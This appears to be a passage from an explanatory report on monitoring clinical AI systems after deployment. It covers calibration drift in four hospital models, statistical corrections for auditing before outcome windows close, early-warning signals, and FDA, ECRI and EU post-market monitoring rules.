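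For long-term illnesses, researchers could measure something that changes sooner than the death rate. For example, they could record the blood pressure of everyone who had a high reading at the first visit, then measure it again six months later. If readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, about 1,400 patients would be enough to detect an average difference of 3 mmHg, again before allowing for clustering. Researchers would have to include all these patients, not only those an officer diagnosed, because AI might change who is diagnosed. The results would also help resolve the disagreement in Kano about the value of treating high blood pressure.

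## Monitoring hospital AI while outcomes are still pending

A hospital that already uses clinical AI has to keep deciding whether to leave it switched on, often before it knows what happened to the latest patients. Researchers can wait six months for a second blood pressure reading, but a faulty model in a hospital can affect thousands of decisions within a few weeks. In breast screening, the wait for outcomes lasts years.

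### Four systems followed for up to two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during that time. The study compared their accuracy before deployment, in the first six months of use, and in the months after that.

| System | Outcome | Usual delay before the outcome is known | AUROC (before, first 6 months, later) | Calibration slope (before, first 6 months, later) |
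|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | Clinical diagnosis of sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | Confirmed diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk from CT and MRI scans | Adverse outcome within 30 days | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

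The calibration slope measures whether the differences between predicted risks are the right size. It is 1 when they are and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. At system A's later slope of 0.71, a patient whose predicted odds were four times another's had real odds only about 2.7 times as high.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier than discrimination, so a hospital that tracks only the AUROC will notice trouble late. Systems A and B support this conclusion, because their AUROC had hardly moved after six months while their calibration slopes were already clearly below 1. System D fits less well, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period while the confidence interval for its slope still included 1. A hospital would do better to track both AUROC and calibration.

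Some of the fall in the slopes may be due to successful early treatment. Ward teams used system A's scores to decide which patients to review, and preventing the predicted outcomes in those patients would lower the slope, much as Kaiser's support programme made its readmission score seem to over-predict. Kopanitsa acknowledges that predictions can change outcomes in this way but did not model the effect.

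The study also tracked signals that can be measured without outcomes. Calibration got worse as more of the models' inputs went missing or arrived late, particularly recent vital signs and laboratory results. In system A, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs, compared with −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. Two quantities that both worsen over two years will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The pooled analysis allowed for a steady trend over time, and changes in the inputs tended to come before the loss of calibration, but Kopanitsa presents these results only as associations.

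The study does not identify the systems, vendors or local workflows, so a hospital can't tell whether it has bought one of these products, and outside researchers can't test the same software elsewhere. All four systems belonged to one organisation, where a single badly managed change to the record system could have damaged several at once. The study also excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, so it leaves out any case where somebody noticed a problem and fixed it. It therefore shows that models can decay when left alone, but not how fast a typical one does. It measured the models' accuracy but did not examine whether patients fared better or worse.

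System D's results arrive after a delay of 7 to 30 days, and the early ones are misleading. Any result that is final after a week must be bad, because a patient can't be counted as safe until all 30 days have passed.

### Counting before the outcome window closes

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients as they leave hospital and gives them an average 90-day risk of 4%, so the auditor expects 40 events. Among earlier patients, half of the events within 90 days happened by day 30. If the model is accurate and nothing has changed, an audit at day 30 should find about 20 events.

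An auditor who records the other 980 patients as event-free gets a rate of 2% and concludes that the model predicts twice the real risk. Leaving out patients whose outcomes are still pending is even worse, because only the 20 patients with events remain and the rate becomes 100%.

The remedy is to divide the events observed so far by the share that should have appeared by then. Let *F*(*t*) be that share, *t* days after the prediction:

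estimated events in the whole window = events observed by day *t* / *F*(*t*)

Here 20 / 0.5 gives 40, which matches the prediction. *F*(*t*) should come from earlier patients whose windows have closed and include the time paperwork takes. An event that happens on day 28 but reaches the auditor's records on day 35 counts as late.

In a working hospital the patients have different lengths of follow-up, so it is easier to adjust the prediction than the count. The auditor multiplies each patient's score *S* by the share for that patient's own follow-up time and adds up the results:

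events expected so far = Σ *S* × *F*(*t*)

Suppose the hospital scores 1,000 such patients every 30 days, and 80% of events appear by day 60. On day 90, the three groups scored on days 0, 30 and 60 should have produced 40, 32 and 20 events, or 92 in total. An auditor who expected all 120 would find a 23% shortfall unrelated to the model.

The corrected total is unbiased but still uncertain. With 20 events, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 62. If the auditor waits until day 90 and counts 40 events, the interval narrows to about 29 to 54. Looking much earlier is hardly worthwhile. If a tenth of the events appear in the first ten days, the auditor will have about four, and the interval will run from 11 to 102.

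Correcting the total number of events doesn't correct the estimate of the model's sensitivity. Patients who come to harm quickly are often visibly ill when they leave the hospital, so they may be easier for a model to identify. Suppose it flags 18 of the 20 patients with early events but only 10 of the 20 with later ones. Its sensitivity is 90% at day 30 and 70% at day 90. Dividing both day-30 counts by 0.5, the share of events that happen by then, gives 36 out of 40, which is still 90%. The auditor could use separate shares for flagged and unflagged patients, here 18 of 28 and 2 of 12, but the estimate of how many events the model missed would then depend on the two unflagged patients with early events.

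The more serious weakness is that *F*(*t*) describes earlier patients. If the timing changes, the correction gives the wrong answer:

| What changed | Events by day 30 | Corrected estimate | Events by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| The same events happen sooner | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| The same events happen later | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| There are more events, and they happen later | 20 | 40 | 60 |

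In the last row, the model has become badly wrong and the audit does not detect it. This could happen if more patients than usual were at risk one winter, but the hospital had just begun phoning patients in the first two weeks after discharge, which postponed many readmissions. The model can also change the timing of outcomes itself. If it leads to earlier cancer diagnoses, more events will be recorded early even if the number of cancers stays the same. A new laboratory backlog will delay diagnoses, so fewer events will be recorded early.

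Auditors can watch for such shifts by recalculating the day-30 share for each group of patients once its window closes. But the newest group with a known share is always at least 90 days old, so a change in timing will distort several audits before auditors learn about it. Comparing events in the first ten days with events in the first 30 gives an earlier hint, though with 20 events the comparison will be very imprecise.

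Waiting for day 90 avoids any assumption about timing, as long as the records are complete by then. But a hospital scoring 1,000 patients a month will have scored another 2,000 since the day-30 audit. Auditors can use the corrected count to decide whether to investigate, then judge the model's accuracy after the window has closed.

### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

Even the corrected count needs some events, and there may be none in the first days after a prediction. Hospitals can, however, monitor the model's inputs from the first day. A sudden rise in missing laboratory results or in patients' average age suggests that the model is working in conditions its developers did not test. Kopanitsa recommends treating such changes as an early warning and using outcomes to confirm it later.

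Monitoring inputs would miss a change in how those inputs relate to patient outcomes. Suppose a hospital opens a home-nursing service that halves the risk of readmission. The patients' ages, diagnoses and blood tests look the same as before, and every field is complete, but the model now predicts twice the real risk. Input monitoring would also miss a model that was wrong from the start, because nothing has drifted. Inputs can also change harmlessly and cause a false alarm. Kopanitsa's study gives little indication of how often that would happen, since all four systems got worse.

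An auditor can also estimate the model's accuracy from its own scores. Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 discharged patients, with an average predicted risk of 30%, and the scores of the other 900 add up to 10 expected events. If the scores are right, 30 of the flagged patients will have an event and the model will miss 10, giving a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 30%. The auditor can calculate both on the day of discharge. The method is useful when the mix of patients changes, because the estimates will fall if, for instance, more borderline cases arrive.

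The method would miss any loss of calibration because it assumes the scores are accurate. If only 20 flagged patients and 20 unflagged patients have an event, the true sensitivity is 50%, but the estimate remains 75%. Calibration was the first thing to decline in systems A and B. A calibration slope below 1 also means the model is overconfident, so the method would tend to overstate accuracy when a hospital needed a warning.

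Expert review of a random sample does not depend on the model's confidence, and it can catch mistakes within days, even those that cause no harm. The sample has to be random because reviewing only flagged or disputed cases would miss errors that nobody had noticed.

Reviewers would still miss errors that nobody could recognise at the time, such as a melanoma that looks harmless in the photograph. A random sample will also contain few rare failures, so a 5% check of DERM's discharges would find hardly any melanomas. And reviewers may reward good writing, as possibly happened with the notes from the Kenyan clinics.

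A hospital may also overestimate how closely its staff are checking. Marcus Schabacker runs ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), he questions how much protection a hospital gets from requiring a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted. If the clinician only glances at the image, the hospital doesn't know how often she catches a serious error. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to take a device offline before they install it. Otherwise, staff may spot a problem in the inputs in March and still be debating it when the outcomes arrive in June.

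### Who has to follow up

Neither current American plans nor European law requires anyone to track what happened to each patient after an AI system's decision. The American plans are more tentative than the European law. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. These devices are hard to test in advance because users can ask them almost anything and the answers vary.

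The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about the benefits and risks of generative AI-enabled medical devices before they reach the market, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible forms of monitoring: repeating the pre-approval benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of cases, and watching for drift or a decline in performance.

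A manufacturer could use clinician review, drift monitoring and repeated benchmark tests without learning any patient's outcome. The first two have the gaps already described. Repeating a benchmark would detect changes in the software, which matters when a manufacturer builds its device on another company's model and that company updates it. But because the test questions are fixed, the benchmark can't detect changes in the patients or show whether doctors have begun to follow the advice too readily.

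Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for less testing before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterward. A study before approval tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in this change, which it has argued for since 2024, because it helps companies prepare FDA submissions. But it is right that a study before approval provides only a snapshot, as Kopanitsa's four systems illustrate.

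Replacing a study before approval with monitoring afterwards is worthwhile only if the monitoring can find the failures that the study would have found. A trial before approval can compare patients treated with and without the device, which none of the three methods does. Patients are also treated while the device's effects are still uncertain. If the outcome takes 90 days and the company behind the underlying model updates it every two months, each completed audit will describe a version that is no longer in use. The review by Abulibdeh and colleagues showed, however, that there is often little pre-approval outcome evidence to give up.

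The FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency expects from manufacturers. Comments were due by 19 October 2026. The agency also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Lenz (2026) suggests in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency may need new powers to carry out the monitoring ideas. She adds that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after approval to fill some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the main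 guidance followed years later.

The FDA has at least asked about outcomes before. On 30 September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it requested comments on how to measure the performance of all AI-enabled devices in real use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists how to include clinical outcomes in the monitoring data among the topics.

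The FDA has also hired ECRI to start collecting data. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it will recruit hospitals across the United States, analyse 12 months of performance data from the AI devices they use, and publish the results on a public website. It will also test some devices itself. Recruitment runs until the end of March 2027. In the announcement, ECRI promises "clear performance measures" but doesn't specify them or mention patient outcomes.

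That choice will determine whether the project can judge decisions by their results. Twelve months is long enough to count transfers to intensive care or readmissions within 30 days. With a 90-day outcome window, patients from the last three months would need the timing correction or longer follow-up, and the project could not count interval cancers. Hospitals that volunteer may also manage their software better than most, which would make the devices look more reliable than they are elsewhere.

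ECRI also runs a voluntary reporting scheme, which it extended to AI errors in August 2026. The scheme can uncover a failure that no auditor thought to measure, but only if somebody notices it. Staff who can't tell whether an output was wrong are unlikely to report it. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital safety and quality leaders, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure.

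The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, already requires manufacturers to actively and systematically gather data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use. They must also plan to collect clinical data from patients after the device goes on sale, or justify not doing so. This second duty comes closest to requiring outcome data, but the regulation defines clinical data broadly, as information about safety or performance from using the device, so a study that compared the software with radiologists' readings could qualify without following any patient further. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, but this works only when someone suspects the device.

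Article 72 of the EU's AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and hospitals will have to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Article 72 does not specifically require data on patient outcomes either. These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

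Both laws place most of the work on the manufacturer. But the readmissions, biopsies and deaths that would show whether the software was right are recorded in hospital files and national registries, which manufacturers usually can't search without help from the hospitals and agencies that hold them.
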